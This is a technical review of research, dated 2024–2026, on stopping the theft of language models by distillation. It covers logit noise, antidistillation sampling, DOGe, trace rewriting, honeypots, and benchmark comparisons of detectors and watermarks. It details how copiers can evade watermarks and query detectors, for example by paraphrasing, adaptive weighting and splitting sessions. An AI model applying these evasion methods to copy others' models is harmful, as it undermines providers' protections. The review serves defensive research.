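Neither of the 2026 studies that broke ArrowCloak tests or cites Amulet, so their results don't show whether Amulet's guarantee holds. Zhou, Li and colleagues recommend blending both rows and columns, which favors an approach like Amulet's, but their evidence comes from much sparser blending than Amulet uses.

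Mao and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only the model's answers. These attacks are easier on a device than through an API, because the device's owner can query the model continuously and no provider can count the queries or close the account.

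## Changing outputs so that they teach a copier less, 2024–2026

A provider has to answer anyone who pays, but it can change its answers so that a copier learns less from them. Wallace and colleagues tried this with translations in 2020, and the "nasty teacher" method did it with an image classifier's probabilities in 2021. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, both to the logits that some APIs return and to the text itself.

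### Hiding the width of the model

The attack on the last layer finds a model's width by counting the independent vectors that its logits combine, and noise can hide that pattern. But Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found that every obvious fix would either drastically change the model's architecture or make the API much less useful. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) looked for noise that an attacker can't remove and a customer would hardly notice.

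Adding simple noise to a model's answers does not stop an attacker from copying it. If the provider adds the same noise to every answer, the attacker can cancel it by subtracting one answer from another. If the provider draws fresh noise each time, the attacker can repeat a prompt and average the results. In Boyle and colleagues' tests, fresh noise began to fail at around 40 repetitions.

Boyle and colleagues borrow the idea of a secret key from the green-list watermark, so that a repeated prompt always receives the same noise and averaging doesn't help. They derive the noise from the key and the model's internal numbers, which depend on the whole prompt. If they used the last few tokens instead, as the watermark does, an attacker could end every prompt with the same words and receive the same noise each time.

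Noise can also change which token comes first. Adding 3 to a random tenth of the logits lowered Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 57.78% to 44.75%. Boyle and colleagues tried sorting the noise so that the largest logit received the largest amount, which preserves the order, but the sorted noise by itself revealed the width. Their final method first applies the softplus function to each logit z:

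ln(1 + e^(αz))

This pushes negative logits towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost proportional to αz. The provider picks a random α between 1 and 4 for each prompt, which widens the gaps between the leading tokens' logits, and then adds noise to a quarter of the logits. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower is better.

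| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Does an attack find the width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | Yes |
| Bell-curve noise on a quarter of them | 55.28% | 3.58 | No |
| Softplus alone | 57.78% | 3.26 | Yes, by inverting the function |
| Softplus, then +1 on a quarter of them | 56.67% | 3.35 | Approximately |
| Softplus, then bell-curve noise on a quarter of them | 56.55% | 3.37 | No |

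The last row is a good result, but the evidence for it is failed attacks rather than a proof, and the experiments covered only Mistral-7B and GPT-2. The method also distorts the probabilities far more than plain noise does, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.27 compared with 0.12, so they would mislead a customer who uses them to judge how sure the model is. The provider could at least leave the text unchanged by choosing each token from the original logits and altering only the numbers it returns, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes.

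### Logits that carry less to a student

Hiding the width doesn't stop distillation. A student can still learn from a teacher's probabilities that "Sydney" is a more sensible mistake than "banana". Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, measure this kind of information with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(X; Z | Y)

X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token and Z is the list of logits. The quantity measures how much the logits reveal about the text to someone who already knows the next token. "The capital of Australia is" and "Parliament House is in" can both lead to "Canberra", but the next most likely words will differ. If the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 100% in both cases, a student would learn no more from the logits than from the word itself.

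Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a learned matrix before releasing them. They train the matrix to keep the correct token likely and to mislead a simulated student. To mislead the student, they increase the angle between the directions in which the original and altered logits would push its parameters. They tested the method on several models, including the Llama 3 series, against four distillation algorithms, and report that students did significantly worse while the teachers kept their accuracy.

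They also prove that multiplying by a matrix can never increase the conditional mutual information. This guarantee is weak because an invertible matrix leaves the quantity unchanged, so the protection has to come from the training. The method also does not replace the noise of Boyle and colleagues. Logits multiplied by a fixed matrix are still mixtures of the same small number of lists, and the width generally remains visible.

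At best, this defence could make an API reveal nothing beyond the chosen token. A provider can already do that by returning only text, but DeepSeek's student models show how much a model can learn from text. Without logits, the provider can alter only the words that customers read. *JudgeStealer* notes that few defences for language models rely purely on altering outputs. Reasoning models leave some room to alter outputs, because the final answer has to be right but the reasoning before it can take many forms.

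### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how each token is chosen. The method favours tokens that are likely under the teacher but would make a student worse at a chosen task. A small proxy model again stands in for the thief's unknown student, and a loss ℓ measures the proxy's ability on a set of worked problems.

The direct way to judge a token would be to fine-tune the proxy on it for one small step and measure the loss again:

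Δ = ℓ(θ + η∇log p) − ℓ(θ)

θ stands for the proxy's parameters, ∇log p is the direction that makes the token more likely, and η is the size of the step. A positive Δ means the token does harm. But the provider would have to repeat this calculation for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer.

Savani and colleagues avoid this with a neat trick. For a small step, Δ/η is close to the product ∇ℓ · ∇log p, which is the same whichever of the two directions comes first. Instead of moving the proxy towards the token and checking its loss, they can move the proxy in the direction that raises its loss and check the token:

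Δ̂ = [log p(token; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

They make the damaged copy of the proxy once, with a very small ε. At each position they then run the damaged and undamaged copies once each, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token gets a positive score if the damaged copy likes it more than the undamaged one does. The provider picks the next token with a probability proportional to

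exp(log p_T / τ + λΔ̂)

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. The following example continues "Half of 100 is" at a temperature of 1, with invented scores:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Harm score Δ̂ | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | −1 | 73.9% | 42.6% |
| roughly | 9% | 1 | 20.1% | 31.5% |
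| fiber | 1% | 3 | 6.1% | 25.9% |

With a high enough λ, a word that the teacher had almost ruled out becomes a common choice.

In the experiments, the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a Qwen model and the thief's student a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, so the defence had to work against a different model family from the one used to design it. The tests were GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while writing traces that left the student less accurate than before training. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its outputs more random, had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

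That is a clear improvement on adding randomness, but a drop to 70% is still large for a teacher that scores about 87% on GSM8K without a defence. Libon and colleagues describe the tradeoff as roughly a 40% loss for the student against 20% for the teacher.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how readable the traces are. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, its trace about a girl saving for a wallet is readable, with one slip ("1000 minus 95") that the teacher corrects at once. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" repeated several times, then contains an apology for being designed only to provide XML-RPC requests. A clean, step-by-step solution with the right answer, $1,200, follows that trace, so a copier could throw away the trace and train on the solution.

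### Retraining the teacher's last layer

Antidistillation sampling needs two runs of the proxy for every token. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, avoid this cost by training the defence into the teacher. They fine-tune only its last layer, with a loss that amounts to

L = L_task − λ · KL(teacher‖proxy)

The first term keeps the teacher good at its task. The second rewards it for writing text to which a typical student model would assign low probability, much as the nasty teacher did with image labels. Li and colleagues apply the second term only to the reasoning, not the final answer. Training takes 100 steps, and a provider can switch the defence on or off by swapping one layer.

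The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy for the same DeepSeek teacher after defensive training on GSM8K. Each student had about 1 billion parameters. ARC tests scientific reasoning, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning.

| Test | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
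| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

A second teacher, Qwen3-8B, gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, while its students lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points across the four tests.

It is hard to tell how much stolen ability the defence removed, because Li and colleagues describe the baseline student in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the published model before any distillation. The defence is also sensitive to the choice of λ. It gave only modest protection at a third of the chosen value, and at about three times the chosen value the performance of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero.

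### Rewriting the reasoning

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes how a second model can follow instructions to rewrite each trace so that it is less useful for training. The rewriting software can also plant a watermark. To improve the instructions, the researchers had a language model propose new ones, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and fed the scores back to the language model. They also tried altering the traces using gradient calculations, which worked less well.

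The teacher was again the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and gpt-oss-120b rewrote its outputs. On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. On MATH, the teacher improved by about 22% and student accuracy stayed below 20%. More capable students lost more accuracy.

The defence helps customers and ruins copies, but it uses a rewriting model about 17 times as large as the teacher. The researchers attribute the teacher's gains to this larger model correcting the teacher's mistakes, and a provider protecting its best model has no better model to do this.

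In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that the researchers had published. The median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and 71.7% of the 5,231 traces had five words or fewer. On this test, the defence worked largely by removing the reasoning. That probably also explains why the student didn't recover when the researchers simulated a copier who paraphrased the traces or gave extra weight to their key steps, since a two-word trace has no key steps to recover.

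### Traces that people have to read

Many customers read a model's reasoning to check its answer. A provider that fills the reasoning with odd words or pointless detours misleads these customers and also warns a copier that something is wrong. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) makes both criticisms of antidistillation sampling and DOGe. In one of its DOGe examples, the trace contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line".

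Li and colleagues had checked this by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether samples of their teacher's reasoning seemed natural. It rated between 19% and 31% of them unnatural, depending on the test. They found this reassuring, but customers might object if about a quarter of the traces seemed strange. They give no figure for the undefended teacher, and they instructed Gemini to count needless double-checking, which reasoning models do anyway, as unnatural. It is therefore unknown how many of the unnatural traces were due to the defence.

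Hartman and colleagues delete a few sentences from a reasoning trace instead of disturbing every token. Their method builds on research by Bogdan and colleagues, who found that a few sentences, which they called thought anchors, have an outsized influence on the rest of a trace. Many of these anchors are plans or second thoughts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

To find the anchors, the software uses the teacher's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text as the model writes. Some heads focus repeatedly on the same few sentences, and a sentence scores highly if it receives a lot of attention from those heads later in the trace. The software then deletes up to a set number of sentences, beginning with doubts, plans and self-checks. It keeps most calculations and the final answer. The method requires one extra run of the teacher per trace and no proxy.

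Before testing the defence, Hartman and colleagues checked whether students pick up a teacher's anchors. They compared how the DeepSeek teacher and a Llama student ranked the sentences in 128 traces by importance. After distillation, the correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on MATH problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on MMLU. These increases are small, and the student already largely agreed with the teacher before distillation. The researchers report that the deletions consistently hindered distillation from two teachers, the DeepSeek model and Gemma 3 12B, to students from three model families.

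The edited trace reads smoothly, but it can still mislead. A customer who never sees "Wait, I made a mistake" cannot tell that the model corrected itself. A copier might also use another model to fill the gaps. Allouah and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers.

### The knowledge honeypot

Dai and Dong try to waste a copier's queries without degrading the answers. They prepared 1,500 topics for each of two fields, medicine and finance. The topics are factual but outdated or peripheral, such as humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept a topic only if training a test model on it raised the model's score by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer about each topic mentions three other topics.

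When a customer's session looks suspicious, the software adds to each answer a sentence that mentions one of these obscure topics. Dai and Dong assume that the copier is a program that takes names from previous answers and queries the model about those its student handles worst. A query about an obscure topic returns three more such topics, so the program uses up its budget on knowledge that hardly helps the student.

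The software scores each query for suspicion by adding up points. Every query starts with 0.20. A length of at least eight tokens adds 0.15, words such as "define" or "explain" add as much as 0.15, and the session's length adds as much as 0.35. Above 0.6, the software adds a true but irrelevant sentence to the end of each answer. If the provider assumes that a copier will send 1,000 queries, a session full of "explain" questions passes 0.6 after about 143 of them. But any session of questions at least eight tokens long passes it after about 358, so an honest customer who asks many questions would eventually get the added sentences too. Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users.

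The defence had a modest effect on copiers. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1 as the original and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, it reduced the student's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average across medical, financial and legal questions. A copier can delay the defence's effect by splitting queries among several sessions. The defence also has less effect on a copier who doesn't base questions on earlier answers, such as one using a long list of prompts prepared in advance.

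### Whether a good explanation can be hard to learn from

These defences are likely to always make a model's answers less useful to customers, because removing what a student model needs will probably also remove what customers are paying for. People find an explanation useful when its steps are correct, relevant and easy to follow, and fine-tuning a student on that explanation makes it more likely to write the same steps.

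An experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows that reasoning can teach a copier much more than answers alone. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.76% on GSM8K before this training. Training on questions and bare answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on reasoning from three commercial models raised it to 52–55%. Reasoning helped less on MATH, where the model scored 11.25% after training on bare answers and 12–16% after training on reasoning.

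The argument has some gaps that a defender can use. A person reads one explanation at a time and skips over an odd word, whereas a student model learns patterns from thousands of examples. Some customers need only a program that runs, not an explanation. Antidistillation sampling can reduce a student's performance more than its teacher's because people and student models learn somewhat differently. However, a copier can choose which explanations to train on.

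Allouah and colleagues built their test around this possibility. Most earlier tests had assumed a passive student that trains equally on everything it receives. Their adaptive student gives each trace a weight proportional to

exp(ηv)

where v estimates how much a training step on that trace would improve the student's results on a separate set of problems. This is essentially the calculation behind antidistillation sampling, turned to the copier's advantage. If one trace has a v of 2 and another −2, and η is 0.5, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. A trace that repeats the word "raiding" for line after line gets a low v.

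They treat the contest as a game and also work out the provider's best reply to a given student, which is to multiply the probability of each output by exp(−λv). Antidistillation sampling approximates this rule. A cheaper version replaces v with the difference between the teacher's and a proxy's log-probabilities, which leads to a method they call Product-of-Experts:

p ∝ p_T^(1−γ) · p_S^γ

Here p_S is the proxy's probability. The method favours tokens that are likely under both models and needs no damaged copy of the proxy. At the settings below, γ is 0.65 or 0.75, so the small proxy has more influence on each token than the teacher.

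The models were the same as in Savani and colleagues' experiments.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
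| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by 5 points and a passive student's by 23, but it lowers an adaptive student's by only 5. The trade-off is somewhat better for the provider on MATH, though the student learned little there even without a defence.

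Filtering out obviously damaged traces accounts for little of the recovery. Allouah and colleagues trained passive students after removing every trace that contained an unexpected alphabet or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. Against antidistillation sampling, this raised the student's accuracy by only 2.6 points, and the adaptive student still scored 15.7 points higher. Hartman and colleagues are right that visible damage invites filtering, but a copier gains much more by weighting the traces by their value.

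Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score how easily a person could check each trace. Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation than antidistillation sampling, produced more high-scoring traces on both tests. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces mostly agreed with Claude's scores. Antidistillation sampling also depended heavily on its proxy model. When the researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half the size and kept the same λ, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21.4%, and they had to find a new value for λ.

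The adaptive student needs a separate set of problems with trustworthy solutions, which are easy to find for school mathematics but may not exist for a rarer skill. Otherwise it is a weak attacker, because it only reweights the traces it already has. It doesn't choose better prompts, send more queries or continue with reinforcement learning the way the students in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) do. Allouah and colleagues therefore regard the accuracy it recovers as a lower bound on what a real copier could get.

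## Tests of the defences side by side, 2026

Most results so far come from the groups that designed the defences, and each group chose its own models, attacker and measure. Two studies from 2026 compared several defences under common conditions. Both found most of the defences weak, though this is partly because many of the students had learned little from their teachers in the first place.

### What a defence costs the copier and the customer

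For *DistillGuard* (March 2026), Bo Jiang had Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang applied each defence separately to the same saved answers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. Any systematic difference between the trained copies should therefore come from the defence.

The defences were simpler than most of those in the previous section. A second model paraphrased every answer lightly, heavily or completely. In the poisoning tests, plausible wrong answers replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the teacher's answers. The remaining settings either cut each answer off after 512 or 1,024 tokens or kept only the final answer, without the reasoning.

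Jiang scored each defence with two measures:

distillation effectiveness = defended student's score / undefended student's score

distillation cost = 1 − (defended teacher's score / undefended teacher's score)

An effectiveness of 1 means the student did as well as it would have without the defence, and a cost of 0 means customers lost nothing, so a provider wants both to be low. The table gives the students' scores on competition mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench, marked out of 10), with the average cost across the three.

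| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Complete paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% poisoned | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% poisoned | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
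| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Only one of the 27 results (nine settings on three tests) shows substantial protection. Removing the reasoning cut the mathematics score by more than half, an effectiveness of 0.46. The other 26 values lie between 0.93 and 1.03. On the programming test, which has only 164 problems, every student's score was within four problems of that of the student trained on the undefended model. Jiang suggests that these defences have little effect on code because a program already contains the reasoning that solves the problem.

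Poisoning hurt customers more than the copier. When 30% of the answers were poisoned, the teacher's mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter, but the student's fell by only about one percentage point. The student's conversation scores, however, declined steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes this to the loss of the reasoning content, but the software removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. The software found that answer by searching for signs such as "the answer is" or an equals sign, and it may often have picked out the wrong text or left an answer that the marking program couldn't read. If so, the student also trained on many faulty answers, and its drop to 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone.

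### A student with little to learn

Before distillation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.4% in mathematics, 94.5% in programming and 8.04 in conversation. After training on 10,000 undefended answers from the teacher model, it scored 67.8%, 91.5% and 8.20. Distillation slightly improved its conversation but produced no measurable gain in mathematics or programming.

This undermines Jiang's main measure, because a perfect defence would look useless by it. If the student learned nothing, it would keep its original scores, and its effectiveness would come out at 1.01 in mathematics, 1.03 in programming and 0.98 in conversation.

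The test can only detect defences that leave the student worse than it started. Removing the reasoning did this in mathematics, and poisoning did it in conversation. Paraphrased answers did little damage, but that doesn't show that a student can still gain an ability from them. Jiang argues from these results that an answer rewritten with the same meaning keeps its value for distillation. That may well be true, but testing it requires a student with room to improve.

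### Four kinds of defence and no overall score

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues published the wider comparison, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, with software called MEA-Bench. It covers six attacks and ten defences, which they group by what each defence is meant to achieve:

| Aim | Defences tested | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a copier's queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | Share of attack batches flagged, and of honest ones |
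| Make answers worse for training | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, trace rewriting | Fall in the student's accuracy and fidelity |
| Leave a mark in the student | Antidistillation fingerprinting, GINSEW, the 2024 radioactivity test | Each method's own test statistic |
| Recognise a student without a mark | DuFFin | Whether students resemble the teacher more than other models do |

Liu and colleagues don't combine these results into one score, because a text watermark can work perfectly without making the student model less capable. The watermarks are also scored on different scales, and averaging a probability with a signal-to-noise ratio would be meaningless.

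A separate comparison covered all six attacks. Liu and colleagues used three of them to test altered answers, text marks and DuFFin. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. SeqKD is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to a fixed list of prompts. SODA starts from the SeqKD student and trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. QEDKS writes its own prompts; it starts with three seed questions and adds 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups to earlier answers. Each attack could send 1,000 queries.

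### Altered answers

The table shows each student's average accuracy on six tests after training on normal or altered answers.

| Attack | Normal answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's accuracy by 3.5 points and the student's fidelity score from 0.142 to −0.074. The same defence lowered the SeqKD student's accuracy by less than a point, and the SODA student did slightly better with it than without. DOGe slightly helped the QEDKS student. Trace rewriting lowered accuracy by less than a point in all three attacks. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, and changes this small could easily be due to chance.

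They attribute the uneven results to the different ways in which the attacks use an answer. But the attacks also differed greatly in how much they trained the student. SeqKD went through its 1,000 examples once, in about 31 updates to the student's parameters. QEDKS went through them twice, in about 125 updates, with a learning rate ten times as high. Bad training material can't do much harm to a student that hardly changes during training, so this difference may also explain some of the uneven results.

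The fidelity scores suggest that this happened. On the rescaled BERTScore that Liu and colleagues use, randomly paired sentences would score about zero. The SeqKD student scored −0.019 after training on normal answers, so there was almost no imitation for a defence to disrupt. Of the three attacks, only QEDKS produced a student that clearly resembled its teacher, and it was also the only attack that any defence clearly weakened.

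### Text marks

The text watermarks had similar trouble. For each one, Liu and colleagues ran the test on a student trained on watermarked answers and on another trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher. If the watermark works, the test should tell the two students apart.

| Mark and statistic | Attack | Unmarked answers | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting (p-value) | SeqKD | 1 | 1 |
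| | QEDKS | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| | SODA | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 radioactivity test (p-value) | SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| | QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| | SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

None of the watermarks gave an owner usable evidence. GINSEW, which is missing from the table, is measured by a signal-to-noise ratio, and all six of its values were below 10⁻¹⁹. Liu and colleagues see its clearest separation under QEDKS, but numbers this small look more like rounding errors than a signal.

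The most worrying result came from the 2024 test, which gave a p-value of about one in 38 million for the QEDKS student that had never seen marked text. A value that small would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but here it would have supported a false accusation. Liu and colleagues note that this test's results can move in the wrong direction but don't explain this value. One possible cause is repetition, since students trained on templated questions may repeat phrases, and a test that treats repeated phrases as independent evidence will produce p-values that are too small. Whatever the cause, an owner should try such a test on similarly trained models that haven't seen marked text before accusing anyone.

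These failures don't overturn the original experiments, such as those in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which introduced the radioactivity test. Xu and colleagues found their fingerprint in students trained on as few as 674 programming problems, so a small number of queries can't fully explain the failures. But their students went through those problems three times, with a larger adapter (rank 128, compared with 16 in the benchmark). They also tested each student on the prompts it had trained on, using newly generated answers. Liu and colleagues spread 1,000 queries over many subjects and tested on new prompts, so a faint mark had few chances to reappear.

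### Queries that look like anyone else's

The benchmark's query detectors saw traffic in batches of 50 queries. The table gives the share of batches each one flagged.

| Detector | SeqKD batches | QEDKS batches | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of QEDKS's templated questions and follow-ups but missed nearly all of SeqKD's queries, about 80% of which came from real conversations with chatbots. PRADA, designed in 2018 for image classifiers, missed nearly everything.

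MMD had done much better in an earlier test. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the incoming queries with past honest ones. The score is

MMD² = (average similarity among honest queries) + (average similarity among incoming queries) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

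If the incoming queries are also honest, all three averages should be about the same, say 0.5, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A copier's templated questions might have a similarity of 0.8 with one another and 0.4 with honest queries, which gives 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.5. The detector raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all the scores from comparing honest traffic with other honest traffic, so the provider needs no examples of attacks.

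On windows of 1,500 queries, this method caught every window that consisted entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest ones. It caught 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when a twentieth did. Two of its three designers also worked on the benchmark, where it caught none of the SeqKD batches.

Batch size explains some of the gap. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries, so it is about 30 times larger with 50 queries than with 1,500. The earlier test also used different attacks, consisting of medical questions, templated prompts and text from Wikipedia, and compared them mostly with honest traffic for one narrow task. If a copier sends the same mixture of prompts as ordinary customers, the two groups have the same distribution and a larger batch won't help distinguish them.

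The false-alarm figures in the benchmark mean very little, because Liu and colleagues held back only four honest batches to measure them. PRADA's 25% rate comes from one wrongly flagged batch. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of all honest batches would still flag none of the four about one time in five.

### Recognising a student by its answers

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that works through an API and needs no mark embedded in the model. One part sends prompts about safety and reasoning to the protected model and the suspect model, then compares the style of their replies using a small network trained on models known to be related. The other part gives both models multiple-choice questions from many fields and counts how often they choose the same option, right or wrong.

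The benchmark used only the multiple-choice half, with 508 questions. Agreement with the teacher came out as follows:

| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| QEDKS student | Yes | 46.7% |
| SODA student | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD student | Yes | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 27.8% |

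The usual measure of such a test is the probability that a randomly chosen student scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent model. A perfect test would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. Three students and four other models make 12 pairs, and the student scores higher in two of them, so DuFFin gets 0.167. The two models with the highest agreement had not learned from the teacher's answers in this experiment, so an owner who relied on agreement would accuse them first.

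This comparison puts DuFFin at a disadvantage because the three Qwen models in the lower half of the table were made by the same company as the teacher, so their agreement with it is to be expected. All three students also started from one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B. The SeqKD student agreed with the teacher slightly less often than Qwen2.5-7B did, which is further evidence that the student had barely learned from the teacher.

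DuFFin was also designed for a different kind of theft. Yan and colleagues report a score above 0.99 when the suspects were fine-tuned or compressed copies of the teacher's parameters. Such a copy starts with all of the teacher's knowledge, whereas a distilled student has to learn it from the teacher's answers. The benchmark shows that DuFFin's questions can't be relied on to recognise students, but it provides little evidence of how well they work against someone who copied the file.

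### The price of rewriting

A copier who suspects that the answers are watermarked can reword them before training. Liu and colleagues tested this with an automatic paraphraser called DIPPER and with machine translation into French and back. They trained new 8-billion-parameter SeqKD students on the reworded answers, this time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher. The table gives accuracy, with fidelity in brackets.

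| Mark | No rewording | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | 60.29% (0.325) | 56.67% (0.140) | 48.86% (0.035) |
| GINSEW | 56.31% (0.376) | 56.17% (0.167) | 51.11% (0.047) |
| 2024 radioactivity test | 58.05% (0.377) | 56.05% (0.173) | 48.62% (0.088) |

Paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and its fidelity by more than half. Translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points and eliminated most of the fidelity. A thief who wants a cheap product might accept the losses from paraphrasing.

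The experiment can't show how much rewording helped the copier avoid detection, because the student models had no clear watermark even before it. In the radioactivity test, the p-value was 0.309 before rewording, 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation, all too high to support an accusation of copying.

The tools probably made rewording look more damaging than it needs to be. DIPPER rewrote three sentences at a time without seeing the surrounding text, and a translation system can garble a mathematical solution. In *DistillGuard*, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model rewrote every answer completely, and the student's performance in mathematics and conversation did not fall. Jiang was testing paraphrasing as a defence, but a copier can use the same model to remove a watermark. Complete paraphrasing did more harm to the programming answers, lowering the teacher's own score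 by about 12%, so a copier would do better not to paraphrase code.

### Which way the tests lean

The most serious limit in both studies is that the students were already capable, which hides any gains a defence might have prevented. In the Llama tests, the SeqKD student scored 60.70% after 100 queries, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000, so a hundred times as many answers produced no measurable improvement on the six tests. Defences that alter answers therefore look weaker in these studies than they might against a copier whose student model started with much less ability.

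The choice of teachers probably has the same effect. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and the gap in ability between a small student and the best commercial models is far wider. Jiang also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and the teachers in the benchmark don't normally write long reasoning traces, which antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting were built to spoil. Most of the benchmark's prompts ask for general chat answers, which give these defences less to disrupt. Using teachers and students from the same Qwen family may also have the same effect, since Jiang suggests that a student may learn more easily from a related model.

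The effect of the benchmark's small number of queries is harder to judge. The benchmark mostly used 1,000, while Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS. The benchmark probably underrates watermarking and traffic monitoring, because more marked text should make a mark easier to find in the student, and more traffic should make a copier easier to spot, although a copier can spread the traffic over many accounts. A larger query budget may instead help the copier against defences that alter answers. Libon and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling lost most of its effect when the copier could ask again after a wrong answer.

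Simple attackers make defences look stronger than they are. Jiang's copier sends each prompt once and trains on the reply. This hardly affects the results for defences that failed, since a cleverer copier would do at least as well, but it makes the one success less certain. Jiang notes that a copier who receives only final answers could train the student to write its own reasoning and use those answers to check it, which might recover some of the lost mathematical ability. The benchmark's attackers are more varied, but apart from rewording marked answers, they don't adapt to the defence either.

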